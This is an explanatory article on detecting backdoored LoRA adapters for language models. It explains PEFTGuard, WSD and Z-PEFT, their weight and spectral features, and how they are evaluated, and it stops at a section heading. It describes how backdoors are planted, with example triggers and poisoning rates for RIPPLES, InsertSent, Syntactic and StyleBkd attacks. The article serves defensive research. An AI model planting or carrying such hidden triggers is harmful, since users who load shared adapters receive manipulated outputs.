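# Detecting backdoored LoRA adapters with classifiers trained on their weights

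## LoRA adapters, backdoors and classifying models by their weights

A LoRA adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a large language model behaves. Its maker trains it for a task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and a user loads it on top of a base model, whose own weights don't change. Anyone can publish an adapter on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, and can hide a backdoor in it, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. One way to look for backdoors is to collect many adapters known to be clean or backdoored, train a classifier on their weights, and apply it to a new adapter without running the language model. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first detector of this sort for adapters, and two others, WSD and Z-PEFT, followed in 2026.

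### How LoRA changes a model

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the vectors passing through the network. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them and produces a complete new copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a method that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes each original matrix W and trains only a correction to it.

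If W has d rows and k columns, LoRA trains a matrix B with d rows and r columns, and a matrix A with r rows and k columns. For an input x, the layer then computes

h = Wx + BAx

where it used to compute Wx alone. The product BA has the same shape as W. It is the weight update, usually written ΔW. The number r is the rank: A squeezes the k numbers of the input down to r numbers, and B expands those r numbers into d. A small r therefore limits how complex the update can be. Training begins with random values in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the model starts out unchanged. Hu and colleagues also multiply the product by a constant, α/r, which rescales every entry equally and which the shorthand ΔW = BA leaves out.

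In Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, a typical attention matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A and B together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. An adapter that changes two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers has about 4.2 million parameters, or 0.06% as many as the full model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file required for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A user can keep the adapter separate, swap it for another, or permanently add BA into W so that the model runs at its original speed.

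The matrices that an adapter changes are called its target modules. Each transformer layer has four matrices that can be adapted in its attention part, the query, key, value and output projections (q, k, v and o), and others in its MLP block. Early adapters usually changed only q and v. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) found that this did not match full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but adapting every linear layer did. Whoever trains an adapter chooses its target modules, so two adapters for the same base model may differ in which matrices they change as well as in rank.

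Four variants of LoRA come up often in detection tests. QLoRA stores the frozen base model in 4-bit numbers to save memory and trains the adapter in 16-bit numbers. LoRA+ (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) trains B with a much higher learning rate than A. AdaLoRA writes the update as a product of three matrices and adjusts the rank during training, using a higher rank where the update matters most. DoRA splits each weight matrix into magnitudes and directions and applies the low-rank update to the directions. QLoRA and LoRA+ still produce an ordinary pair of matrices A and B, while AdaLoRA and DoRA add other parameters to the pair.

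### Backdoors and four ways to plant them

Suppose an attacker wants a review classifier that labels any review positive if it contains the sentence "I watched this 3D movie with my friends last Friday." The attacker takes 10,000 labelled reviews, inserts the sentence into 500 negative ones, relabels those 500 as positive, and trains a LoRA adapter on the whole set in the usual way. The inserted sentence is the trigger. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker altered, is 5%. Sun and colleagues used the same rate for all their backdoored adapters.

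The attacker then measures the adapter's clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). If the adapter labels 950 of 1,000 untouched test reviews correctly, its clean accuracy is 95%, and a user who tries it out will find nothing wrong. If it labels 980 of 1,000 negative reviews positive once they contain the trigger, its ASR is 98%. The second test leaves out reviews that were already positive, because a correct answer on those would look like a successful attack. Backdoors can also affect text generation. Sun and colleagues also trained adapters that follow general instructions but produce toxic text when a sentence mentioning "Manchester United" appears in the prompt.

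Most tests of adapter detectors draw on four attacks, which researchers first developed against older, smaller language models. The attacks differ mainly in their triggers.

RIPPLES, from *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020), inserts rare, meaningless tokens such as "cf" and "bb" into text. In one of the paper's examples, a single "cf" moved a model's confidence that a scathing review was positive from 0.10% to 100%. Unlike the attack in the example above, RIPPLES had to survive further fine-tuning by the victim. Kurita and colleagues therefore changed the training loss so that the poisoning and the later fine-tuning would not pull the weights in opposite directions, and they replaced the trigger words' embeddings, the vectors that represent those words inside the model. The gain over plain poisoning depended on the data. When the attacker used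 IMDb film reviews instead of the victim's own dataset, plain poisoning flipped only 14.5% of the test cases after fine-tuning, while RIPPLES flipped all of them. With Yelp or Amazon reviews, plain poisoning also flipped all of them. For adapters, the name has come to mean a simpler attack. Sun and colleagues describe only the insertion of one of five rare words, and an adapter confined to attention matrices has no word embeddings to replace.

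InsertSent uses a fixed sentence as its trigger, as in the example above. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, inserted one at random positions in film reviews, sometimes in the middle of another sentence. The attack succeeded about 95% of the time when they poisoned 1% of the training set, or about 100 of 10,000 reviews.

The Syntactic attack uses a sentence structure as its trigger instead of a particular word. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a paraphrasing model to rewrite sentences in a structure that was rare in the training data: a subordinate clause, a comma, then a subject and a verb phrase. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." Against one defence that filters suspicious inputs, the attack's success rate stayed above 90%,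 while the rate for attacks that insert words or sentences fell to about 50%. It required more poisoning, at 20% to 30% of the training data.

StyleBkd uses a writing style as its trigger. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, poetry, song lyrics or tweets, and trained the victim model to give the attacker's answer whenever the chosen style appeared. In the biblical version, "This is an infuriating film" becomes "How dreadful this movie is." The attack's success rate exceeded 90% in almost all cases. The adapter tests use the biblical style.

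These attacks are several years old but are still used. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests a defence against rare words, a fixed phrase and the same rare sentence structure. For a detector that looks only at weights, the wording of the trigger matters only if learning to respond to a rare word changes an adapter's weights differently from learning to respond to a style.

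### Why shared adapters are a supply-chain risk

A person who downloads an adapter uses the results of someone else's training without seeing the data. Kurita and colleagues compared this to running untrusted software, and noted that an attacker could offer a copy of a standard model or a version specialised for some field. Adapters make such an attack easier, because an attacker needs only a consumer graphics card to train one and the file is small and easy to share. Sun and colleagues report that by January 2024 Hugging Face hosted more than 10,000 adapters, with over 100,000 downloads. Attackers can also combine a backdoored adapter with a benign one that people already want.

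The base model can also contain a backdoor. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) showed that training an adapter on such a model removes the backdoor less reliably than full fine-tuning does. A classifier that inspects only the adapter file would miss that backdoor.

Ordinary testing offers little protection in either case, because a backdoored model behaves well on every input without the trigger and the user does not know the trigger. But the user does have the weights. In Sun and colleagues' threat model, the defender has only the adapter file. The defender does not have the training data or know the trigger, the task or the training settings.

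### From model responses to model weights

A meta-classifier is a classifier that takes models as input. To build one, a defender trains many models, some clean and some with planted backdoors, turns each into a list of numbers, and fits a classifier to separate the two groups. The defender then converts a suspect model in the same way, and the classifier gives it a score.

In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to backdoor detection with a system called MNTD. For each task they trained 2,048 benign and 2,048 backdoored "shadow models", using a dataset 2% as large as the original. To cover a range of attacks, they randomized the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, the target label and the poisoning rate. MNTD uses a model's outputs, not its weights. It feeds the model ten queries and concatenates the outputs,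 which gives 100 numbers for a model with ten output classes. A small neural network then scores this list. The queries start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the classifier to make the responses of clean and backdoored models as different as possible.

MNTD reached an average AUC of 97% across image, speech, tabular and text tasks. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model receives a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Xu and colleagues also tried a version that learned from benign models alone and flagged anything unusual. It did very well on one task but no better than guessing on others, which supports including backdoored examples in training. The full system scored lowest on text, at 89%. Because words are discrete, the method cannot improve a text query through small, gradual changes as it can with an image, so Xu and colleagues had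 to adapt it.

The alternative is to classify a model by its parameters, without querying it. *MLDS* (2021) trained standard classifiers, with no special tuning, on 800 clean and 800 backdoored small networks of each of five types. Most classifiers had high accuracy on four of the types, but the fifth showed no visible separation between clean and backdoored networks. Langosco et al. (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, designed a neural network that takes another network's weights as input and trained it on about 4,000 image classifiers. It detected backdoors with more than 99% accuracy when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers. Langosco et al. report only "some success" with other kinds of triggers.

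Simpler classifiers have also done well. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) used linear classifiers on weights in two public series of detection challenges, one of them the US government's TrojAI programme. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) lists meta-classifiers and methods that try to reconstruct the trigger as the two families with the best results in recent competitions. However, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the trace that a backdoor leaves in the weights varies with the task and the network's architecture. The trace is easier to find in a network with little spare capacity for hiding a backdoor.

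Adapters suit this approach better than whole models do. In a whole model, a backdoor is a slight shift spread over billions of weights that mostly encode other things. An adapter contains only the change that fine-tuning made. That change still mixes the legitimate task with any backdoor, so the classifier has to learn to tell the two apart.

### Scores, thresholds and AUC

A classifier normally gives each adapter a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an adapter counts as backdoored. Detection accuracy is the share of adapters classified correctly at that threshold. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. The two measures can differ widely, as in the following example with five invented adapters.

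| Adapter | True status | Score from classifier 1 | Score from classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | benign | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Q | benign | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| R | benign | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| S | backdoored | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| T | backdoored | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, classifier 1 flags R, S and T. R is its only mistake, so its accuracy is 80%. The AUC is the fraction of pairs of one backdoored and one benign adapter in which the backdoored adapter has the higher score. This is true of five of the six pairs (S scores below R), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

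Classifier 2 scores both backdoored adapters higher than all the benign ones, so its AUC is 1. But every score is above 0.5, so it flags every adapter and its accuracy is only 40%. Without R, the test set would have equal numbers of backdoored and benign adapters, and accuracy would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

A threshold of 0.85 would correct all of classifier 2's errors, but finding it requires labeled adapters of the same kind, which someone screening unfamiliar adapters may not have. A high AUC with poor accuracy means that the scores tend to rank backdoored adapters above benign ones but the threshold is in the wrong place. An AUC near 0.5 means that the scores don't usefully order the adapters, and an AUC near 0 means that the order is reversed, with benign adapters scoring higher than backdoored ones.

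### Singular values

Some detectors work from a short numerical summary of each weight update instead of its millions of entries, and the usual summary rests on singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces. Each piece takes one direction in the input, turns it into one direction in the output, and multiplies it by a certain strength. When the input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and the output directions are too, those strengths are the matrix's singular values. In symbols,

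ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

where each v is an input direction, each u an output direction, and each σ a singular value, listed from the largest down. An update of rank r has at most r singular values above zero, so a rank-8 update to a matrix of 16.8 million entries has no more than eight.

The sizes of an update's singular values show how evenly its effect is spread across directions. For example, a rank-4 update with singular values 3, 3, 3 and 3 and another with 9, 1, 1 and 1 both have a total of 12. The largest value is 25% of the total in the first update and 75% in the second, so most of the second update acts along a single direction. Entropy measures this spread in one number that takes all the values into account. It is about 1.39 for the even set and 0.84 for the concentrated one. Statistics of this kind are called spectral features.

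Singular values also remove an ambiguity in the adapter file. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes the stored numbers but not the product BA, so the model's behaviour and the singular values of BA stay the same.

A backdoor might show up as concentration in the singular values, because "if the trigger is present, give this answer" is a simple rule that one strong direction could carry. *Weight Oracles* (2026) found that one type of backdoor changed how concentrated the value matrix's singular values were in tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights each. A language model that took the weights as input detected this type with an AUC of 0.974, but the same version scored 0.496 on a stealthier type that acted through other parts of the network.

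## How the detectors turn an adapter into a prediction

A meta-classifier needs every adapter as a list of numbers with the same length and order. The three detectors differ mainly in how they produce this list. PEFTGuard (Sun and colleagues) uses every entry of the weight updates, about a billion numbers for an adapter of Llama-2-7B. WSD, described in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026), uses 20 summary statistics. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) computes 49,152 statistics that cover every attention head in the model. A larger input preserves more information about the adapter, but it takes more memory and gives the classifier more chances to learn details that hold only for the adapters it trained on.

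### PEFTGuard: the full weight updates

Sun and colleagues first checked whether backdoors leave a visible trace in an adapter. They took the query weights from adapters for RoBERTa-base, a small language model with 12 layers, and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a two-dimensional map. Benign and backdoored adapters separated to some extent in every layer. PEFTGuard uses a neural network to find the difference from the weight updates themselves.

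The stored matrices A and B are awkward inputs because their shapes depend on the rank r. B has 8 columns at rank 8 and 256 at rank 256, and a network built for one shape cannot accept the other. Different pairs of matrices can also represent the same weight update, because (BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible r-by-r matrix M.

Multiplying the two matrices solves both problems, because BA always has the shape of the original weight matrix, here 4,096 by 4,096, whatever the rank. PEFTGuard builds its input in three steps:

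1. For each layer, compute ΔW = BA for the query matrix and for the value matrix.
2. Stack the two results into a block of size 2 × 4,096 × 4,096.
3. Join the blocks from all 32 layers into one array of size 64 × 4,096 × 4,096.

The array resembles an image with 64 colour channels instead of the usual three. It holds 1,073,741,824 numbers, which take up 4 GiB at four bytes each. A rank-8 adapter that changes the same matrices has 4.2 million parameters, so multiplying out its low-rank factors makes it 256 times larger without adding any information. For a rank-256 adapter, the array is only eight times larger.

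The array is too large to feed directly into a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which each first-layer neuron has a separate weight for every input. A first layer of only 100 neurons would need 107 billion weights, about 15 times as many as Llama-2-7B has. PEFTGuard starts instead with a convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights across the array and computes a weighted sum at each position. This layer needs few weights because it uses the same ones at every position, and its output is much smaller than its input. MLP layers then turn that output into a prediction of 0 for benign or 1 for backdoored.

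Convolutional layers are best known from image recognition, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Neighbouring entries of a weight matrix have no such relation. But all adapters for Llama-2-7B attach to the same frozen weights, so the entry in a given row and column has the same role in each, and it is reasonable to compare adapters entry by entry.

Sun and colleagues also tried other ways of shrinking the array, using adapters trained on AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted into four topics. When they replaced the convolutional layer with average pooling, which keeps only the mean of each region, accuracy fell from 98% to 50% and AUC from 0.996 to 0.742. Positive and negative entries largely cancel in an average, which may explain the drop. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each region, reached 89% accuracy. Two deeper networks, one with extra convolutional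 layers and one that also had residual layers, reached 96% and 98%, so adding depth did not improve accuracy.

In most settings, the dataset consists of 250 benign and 250 backdoored adapters. Sun and colleagues used 360 of these for training, 40 for validation and 100 for testing. They trained the network with Adam, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 1 × 10⁻⁵, which pulls the network's weights slightly towards zero. The batch size was four, so each update used 16 GiB of input and one pass through the training data took 90 updates. They trained each classifier three times and reported the average.

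To detect attacks absent from the training set, they added a contrastive loss, which trains the network to represent adapters with the same label similarly and adapters with different labels differently. They then trained three such networks on the same data and averaged the networks' parameters into a single classifier.

PEFTGuard accepts adapters of any rank, but a trained classifier accepts arrays of only one size, which depends on the base model and the target modules. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers and matrices of 5,120 by 5,120, so its array would be 80 × 5,120 × 5,120, about 2.1 billion numbers. A convolutional layer built for 64 channels cannot take 80, and the MLP expects a fixed number of inputs. An adapter that changes the query, key, value and output matrices of Llama-2-7B produces 128 channels, which would not fit either. Sun and colleagues state that any change in the input's dimensions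 requires a new classifier. They also tried shrinking the arrays from different models to a common size. A classifier trained on the shrunken arrays still worked well, but they left open whether it would work on a model absent from its training set.

### WSD: five statistics for each of four matrices

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues decided in advance what to look for. They reasoned that a backdoor's simple link between trigger and response could dominate an adapter's weight update and concentrate most of the update's strength in a few directions. WSD measures this concentration and the size of the update.

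It examines one transformer layer, the 21st, and computes the weight updates for the query, key, value and output matrices there. For each of the four, it calculates five statistics from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σᵣ or from the entries of ΔW:

| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | strength along the strongest direction |
| Frobenius norm | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²) | overall size of the update |
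| Concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ) | share held by the strongest direction |
| Entropy | −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) | how evenly the strength is spread |
| Kurtosis | mean of (x − μ)⁴, divided by the squared variance, over all entries x of ΔW with mean μ | how far a few entries stand out from the rest |

In practice, the formulas for concentration and entropy include a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. The Frobenius norm can be computed without singular values, as the square root of the sum of all squared entries of ΔW.

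Kurtosis is the only one of the five statistics that the singular values do not determine. Consider a 2-by-2 update with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and another with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). Both have singular values 2 and 0, so the other four statistics are identical. But the first update has a kurtosis of 2.33 because only one entry is nonzero, while the second has a kurtosis of 1 because all four entries have the same magnitude and half are negative.

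Five statistics for each of four matrices give 20 numbers, always in the same order, regardless of rank or model size.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose the layer by placing adapters at different depths and scoring how well benign and backdoored ones separated. The score combines four measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the settings they tried, so it is a relative figure and not an accuracy. At rank 16 the score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27, which supports choosing a late layer.

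The adapters in WSD's main tests have LoRA weights only at layer 21, so the detector reads all of each adapter. An ordinary adapter for Llama-2-7B changes all 32 layers, and WSD would read only layer 21.

### From 20 numbers to a verdict

WSD's classifier is logistic regression, which multiplies each statistic by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The statistics come in very different units, so WSD first standardizes each one by subtracting its average over the training adapters and dividing by its standard deviation. For example, if the value matrix's concentration averages 0.30 in the training set with a standard deviation of 0.05, an adapter with a concentration of 0.40 gets a standardized value of 2.

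The score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b))

where each x is a standardized statistic, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. The formula converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 1.5 gives 0.82, and a total of −1.5 gives 0.18.

Training sets only 21 numbers, the 20 weights and b. It also determines each weight's sign, so if backdoored adapters for some model were less concentrated than benign ones, contrary to the original hypothesis, the weight on concentration would be negative. Logistic regression cannot let the effect of one statistic depend on the value of another. For example, it could not learn that high concentration is suspicious only in small updates. PEFTGuard's network can learn this kind of dependence.

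For each model family, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters for calibration. They fitted the averages, standard deviations and weights on a random 80% of these and chose the threshold, τ, on the remaining 20%. The rule for choosing τ depends on whether the benign and backdoored scores overlap in that 20%.

If every backdoored adapter scores higher than every benign one, the threshold lies a quarter of the way up the gap:

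τ = highest benign score + ¼ × (lowest backdoored score − highest benign score)

If the highest benign score is 0.2 and the lowest backdoored score is 0.8, τ is 0.35. This is below the midpoint of 0.5, so the rule flags most scores that could fall in the gap. The thresholds for the three families tested were 0.417 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.389 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.377 for Gemma-2-2B.

If the scores overlap, the rule picks the threshold with the highest value of Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored adapters flagged minus the share of benign adapters flagged. A threshold that flags 90% of backdoored adapters and 5% of benign ones has a J of 0.85. The rule would pick it over a threshold that flags 95% of backdoored adapters and 15% of benign ones, which has a J of 0.80.

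WSD uses a separate classifier for each model family, even though the input always has 20 numbers, and a new family requires a new set of labelled adapters. The weight-based detector in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also had to be calibrated to its base model.

### Two versions of WSD

The name WSD, for weight-space detection, comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*. That version's abstract describes a method that measures the concentration, entropy and distribution shape of the singular values, and flags adapters that differ from normal patterns. The abstract doesn't mention treating the four attention matrices separately.

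Pitzalis and colleagues, who compare Z-PEFT with WSD, cite the WSD paper under its earlier title. They describe WSD as combining the attention updates of layer 21 and always producing five numbers, which it normalizes against a bank of benign adapters, so their WSD results are for a five-number form. The current version has 20 numbers because, according to Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, averaging over the matrices hides where the signal appears. They expect a summary that merges the matrices to be less robust from one model to another.

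The current 20-number version of WSD could not run unchanged on most of PADBench, the collection of adapters that Pitzalis and colleagues used. Most adapters there change only the query and value matrices, so the ten numbers for key and output would have no data. In the Z-PEFT comparison, WSD scored close to chance on unfamiliar attacks, but that comparison tested the five-number version on adapters quite unlike those it was designed with. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the 20-number version would do.

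### Z-PEFT: a summary of every attention head

Z-PEFT also relies on singular values and logistic regression, but it covers every layer and divides each weight update into smaller parts. The attention part of a transformer layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and can attend to different things in the text. In Llama-2-7B each layer has 32 heads, and each head owns 128 of the 4,096 rows of the query matrix and 128 rows of the value matrix. Z-PEFT cuts each update along these lines into 32 blocks of 128 by 4,096. The block for head h is

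ΔW_h = B_h A

where B_h consists of that head's 128 rows of B. All heads share the same A.

Pitzalis and colleagues expect a backdoor to change the weights in a localized way, because the model learns it from a few highly influential examples and it has to override the model's previous behaviour. If the change mainly affects one head, the singular values of the whole matrix mix it with the changes to the other 31 heads, but computing singular values for each block separately avoids this.

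For each head, Z-PEFT also analyses a third block, the sum of the query and value updates. The model never adds these two matrices, but the singular values of their sum show how much the updates overlap. For example, if each update has a single singular value of 1, the sum has one singular value of 2 when they share the same input and output directions, and two singular values of 1 when their directions are perpendicular. Z-PEFT includes this block only where the two matrices have compatible dimensions. In some newer models, such as Llama-3-8B, the value matrix is smaller than the query matrix.

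Each block yields 16 numbers. Eight are its largest singular values, padded with zeros if it has fewer than eight. The table below shows the other eight, calculated for one block with singular values 3 and 1 and another with 2 and 2.

| Feature | Formula | Values 3, 1 | Values 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Σσᵢ² | 10 | 8 |
| ℓ₂ norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| ℓ₁ norm | Σσᵢ | 4 | 4 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.11 | 2 |
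| Entropy (H) | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Effective rank | e^H | 1.75 | 2 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Excess kurtosis | mean of (σ − μ)⁴ / variance² − 3 | −2 | undefined |

The singular values of each block sum to 4, but the first block is more lopsided. Its largest value is 3/4 of the total, so its concentration is 0.75. Its entropy is −(0.75 log 0.75 + 0.25 log 0.25), or 0.56, and its stable rank is (9 + 1)/9, or 1.11. Stable rank and effective rank both estimate how many directions matter, and both equal 2 for the even block. For the lopsided block, stable rank is much closer to 1 than effective rank is, because squaring the singular values gives the largest one more influence. The excess kurtosis of the even block is undefined because equal values have no variance.

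Z-PEFT computes kurtosis over the singular values, while WSD computes it over the individual entries of the weight update. Z-PEFT therefore could not distinguish the two 2-by-2 updates in the earlier example if each were the block of a single head.

Some of the 16 numbers can be computed from others. Energy is the square of the ℓ₂ norm, and effective rank is an exponential of entropy. Logistic regression only takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it cannot derive one form from the other. Supplying both lets it use whichever separates the two groups better.

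The features also differ in how they respond to scaling an update. Multiplying a whole update by ten multiplies its singular values and both norms by ten and its energy by 100, but leaves stable rank, entropy, effective rank, concentration and kurtosis unchanged. LoRA multiplies BA by the constant α/r when the model runs, while the formulas for all three detectors use BA alone. Under these formulas, two adapters with the same A and B but different values of α would give the detectors identical inputs, even though they would act on the model with different strength.

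Rank affects the features even without a backdoor. If all singular values are equal, a rank-8 update has a concentration of 0.125 and an entropy of 2.08, while a rank-16 update has a concentration of 0.0625 and an entropy of 2.77. Feature values may therefore shift when a classifier trained on adapters of one rank is used on adapters of another, although the number of features stays the same. This effect is limited for Z-PEFT because a block with 128 rows has at most 128 nonzero singular values, so raising the rank from 128 to 2,048 does not add more.

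For Llama-2-7B, Z-PEFT's full input has 32 layers × 32 heads × 3 blocks × 16 features, or 49,152 numbers. They take up 192 KiB, about 1/21,845 the size of PEFTGuard's array. In one experiment, Pitzalis and colleagues used 850 training adapters of rank 256. PEFTGuard's arrays for these adapters would have needed 3.3 TiB of memory, more than the researchers' machines had, while Z-PEFT's features fit in a 164 MiB file.

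### Finding singular values without building the matrix

Computing the singular values of a large matrix is slow, and most of the work would be wasted on an update of low rank. Both spectral detectors avoid it with QR decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into two factors. The factor Q has columns that are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. The factor R holds the remaining information and is small if the original matrix is tall and thin. For one head, the calculation has three steps:

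1. Split B_h into Q_b R_b.
2. Split Aᵀ, which is A with its rows and columns exchanged, into Q_a R_a.
3. Multiply R_b by R_aᵀ and compute the singular values of the result.

This works because

ΔW_h = B_h A = Q_b (R_b R_aᵀ) Q_aᵀ

The outer factors Q_b and Q_aᵀ determine only the directions of the update. All of its strength is in the core, R_b R_aᵀ, which has the same singular values as ΔW_h, apart from extra zeros.

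A rank-1 example is easy to check by hand. Let B be a column with entries 3 and 4, and let A be the row (1, 2, 2). The QR step factors B into the direction (0.6, 0.8) times its length, 5, and Aᵀ into the direction (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) times its length, 3. The core is the single number 5 × 3 = 15. The full product has rows (3, 6, 6) and (4, 8, 8), and its squared entries sum to 225. It has only one nonzero singular value, so that value is √225 = 15, which matches the core.

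For a rank-8 adapter of Llama-2-7B, the core for one head is 8 by 8 and has 64 entries, while the block has 524,288. At rank 256, the core is 128 by 256, which is still 16 times smaller than the block. The same method works for the sum of the query and value updates, because placing the two B matrices side by side and stacking the two A matrices vertically gives a pair whose product is that sum, with up to twice the rank.

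WSD uses the same shortcut for four of its five statistics. Unlike Z-PEFT, which never builds ΔW, WSD has to build it in full for the fifth, kurtosis, because kurtosis depends on the individual entries.

An AdaLoRA adapter has three factors, the middle of which rescales each direction. Z-PEFT first multiplies this middle factor into one of the outer two. DoRA also trains magnitudes that are not part of the product BA, so a detector that computes only BA leaves them out.

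### Fitting 49,152 weights

Z-PEFT's logistic regression has the same form as WSD's, with one weight for each standardized feature. But in the experiment above it has 49,152 weights and only 850 training adapters. With so many features, many different sets of weights will typically separate the backdoored training adapters from the clean ones perfectly, and many of those sets would rely on coincidences. Pitzalis and colleagues therefore add an L2 penalty, which makes training minimize the sum of the squared weights as well as the errors. This favours many small weights over a few large ones.

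They choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. They divide the training adapters into several parts and, for each part, train a classifier on the others and test it on that part. They try six penalty strengths, each with and without extra weight for the rarer class, and keep the combination with the highest average AUC.

Pitzalis and colleagues chose a simple classifier because its results would reflect the quality of the features and because each feature's contribution to a prediction is easy to calculate. A more complex classifier might score higher.

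They set the threshold in their tests using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a real user would not know. If there are n, they flag the n adapters with the highest scores. Two of the five invented adapters in the earlier table are backdoored, so this rule would flag the top two, giving classifier 2 an accuracy of 100% instead of the 40% it had with a threshold of 0.5. Because the rule always flags n adapters, a benign adapter is flagged for every backdoored one missed, so the two kinds of error are equal in number.

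Pitzalis and colleagues say that this accuracy measures how well the scores separate the two groups, and that real use would need a calibrated threshold. Accuracy figures for the three detectors are not directly comparable because each detector turns scores into predictions differently. WSD uses a threshold fixed before the test. PEFTGuard uses the network's output of 0 or 1, and Sun and colleagues describe no separate step to adjust it. AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

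### What each design keeps and discards

| | PEFTGuard | WSD | Z-PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers read | all | one | all |
| Matrices read | q and v in most tests | q, k, v and o | q, v and their sum |
| Numbers for Llama-2-7B | 1,073,741,824 | 20 | 49,152 |
| Form of the input | every entry of ΔW | 5 statistics per matrix | 16 statistics per head and block |
| Classifier | convolutional layer and MLP | logistic regression | logistic regression |
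| Directions of the update | kept | lost, except for their effect on kurtosis | lost |

The last row shows the most important difference. Singular values measure how strongly an update acts but not what it acts on. One update might respond to a rare trigger word and another to the general tone of a review. If their singular values match in every head, Z-PEFT gives them the same score. PEFTGuard's array also contains the directions, so its network can in principle distinguish the two updates.

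Pitzalis and colleagues regard the loss of the directions as an advantage. The directions of a backdoored update presumably depend on the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer, so a network trained on them may learn to recognize one particular attack. A classifier that never receives the directions cannot make this mistake. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that backdoors with different triggers still produce similar singular values. Z-PEFT could not detect a backdoored adapter that had normal singular values and differed from benign adapters only in direction, even with more training data.

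They also argue that separating the heads reveals signs of a backdoor that summaries of whole matrices miss. Their comparison with WSD does not isolate this effect. Z-PEFT uses 32 layers while WSD uses one, and it computes more statistics for each block, so its better results could come from any of these differences. A direct test would compute the same 16 statistics in all layers, once per head and once per whole matrix.

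As described, none of the three detectors uses the MLP matrices, which many adapters also change, so a backdoor confined to those matrices would not affect any detector's inputs. The detectors also do not use the base model's weights, although an update's effect depends on the weights it is added to. This is not a problem as long as all the adapters in training and testing share the same base model, because the base weights are then the same.

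Changing the base model changes what the inputs mean, and often how many there are. Z-PEFT's features follow a fixed order of layers, blocks and heads. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers with 40 heads each, so its adapters produce 76,800 features, and a classifier with 49,152 weights cannot process them. WSD's 20 numbers can be computed for any model with the four attention matrices and at least 21 layers. However, the 21st layer is near the end of a 26-layer model such as Gemma-2-2B but near the middle of a 40-layer one. The averages WSD uses to standardize the numbers also come from a single model family.

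## Tests on adapters made like the training set

The easiest test for a meta-classifier uses new adapters made the same way as its training adapters, with the same base model, dataset, attack and training settings. Pitzalis and colleagues call this the closed-world setting. All three detectors have scored close to 100% in such a test. A high score shows only that the classifier can separate the clean and backdoored adapters its makers produced, and it means more if those adapters are varied. The adapters for PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT come from one collection, PADBench.

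### What PADBench contains

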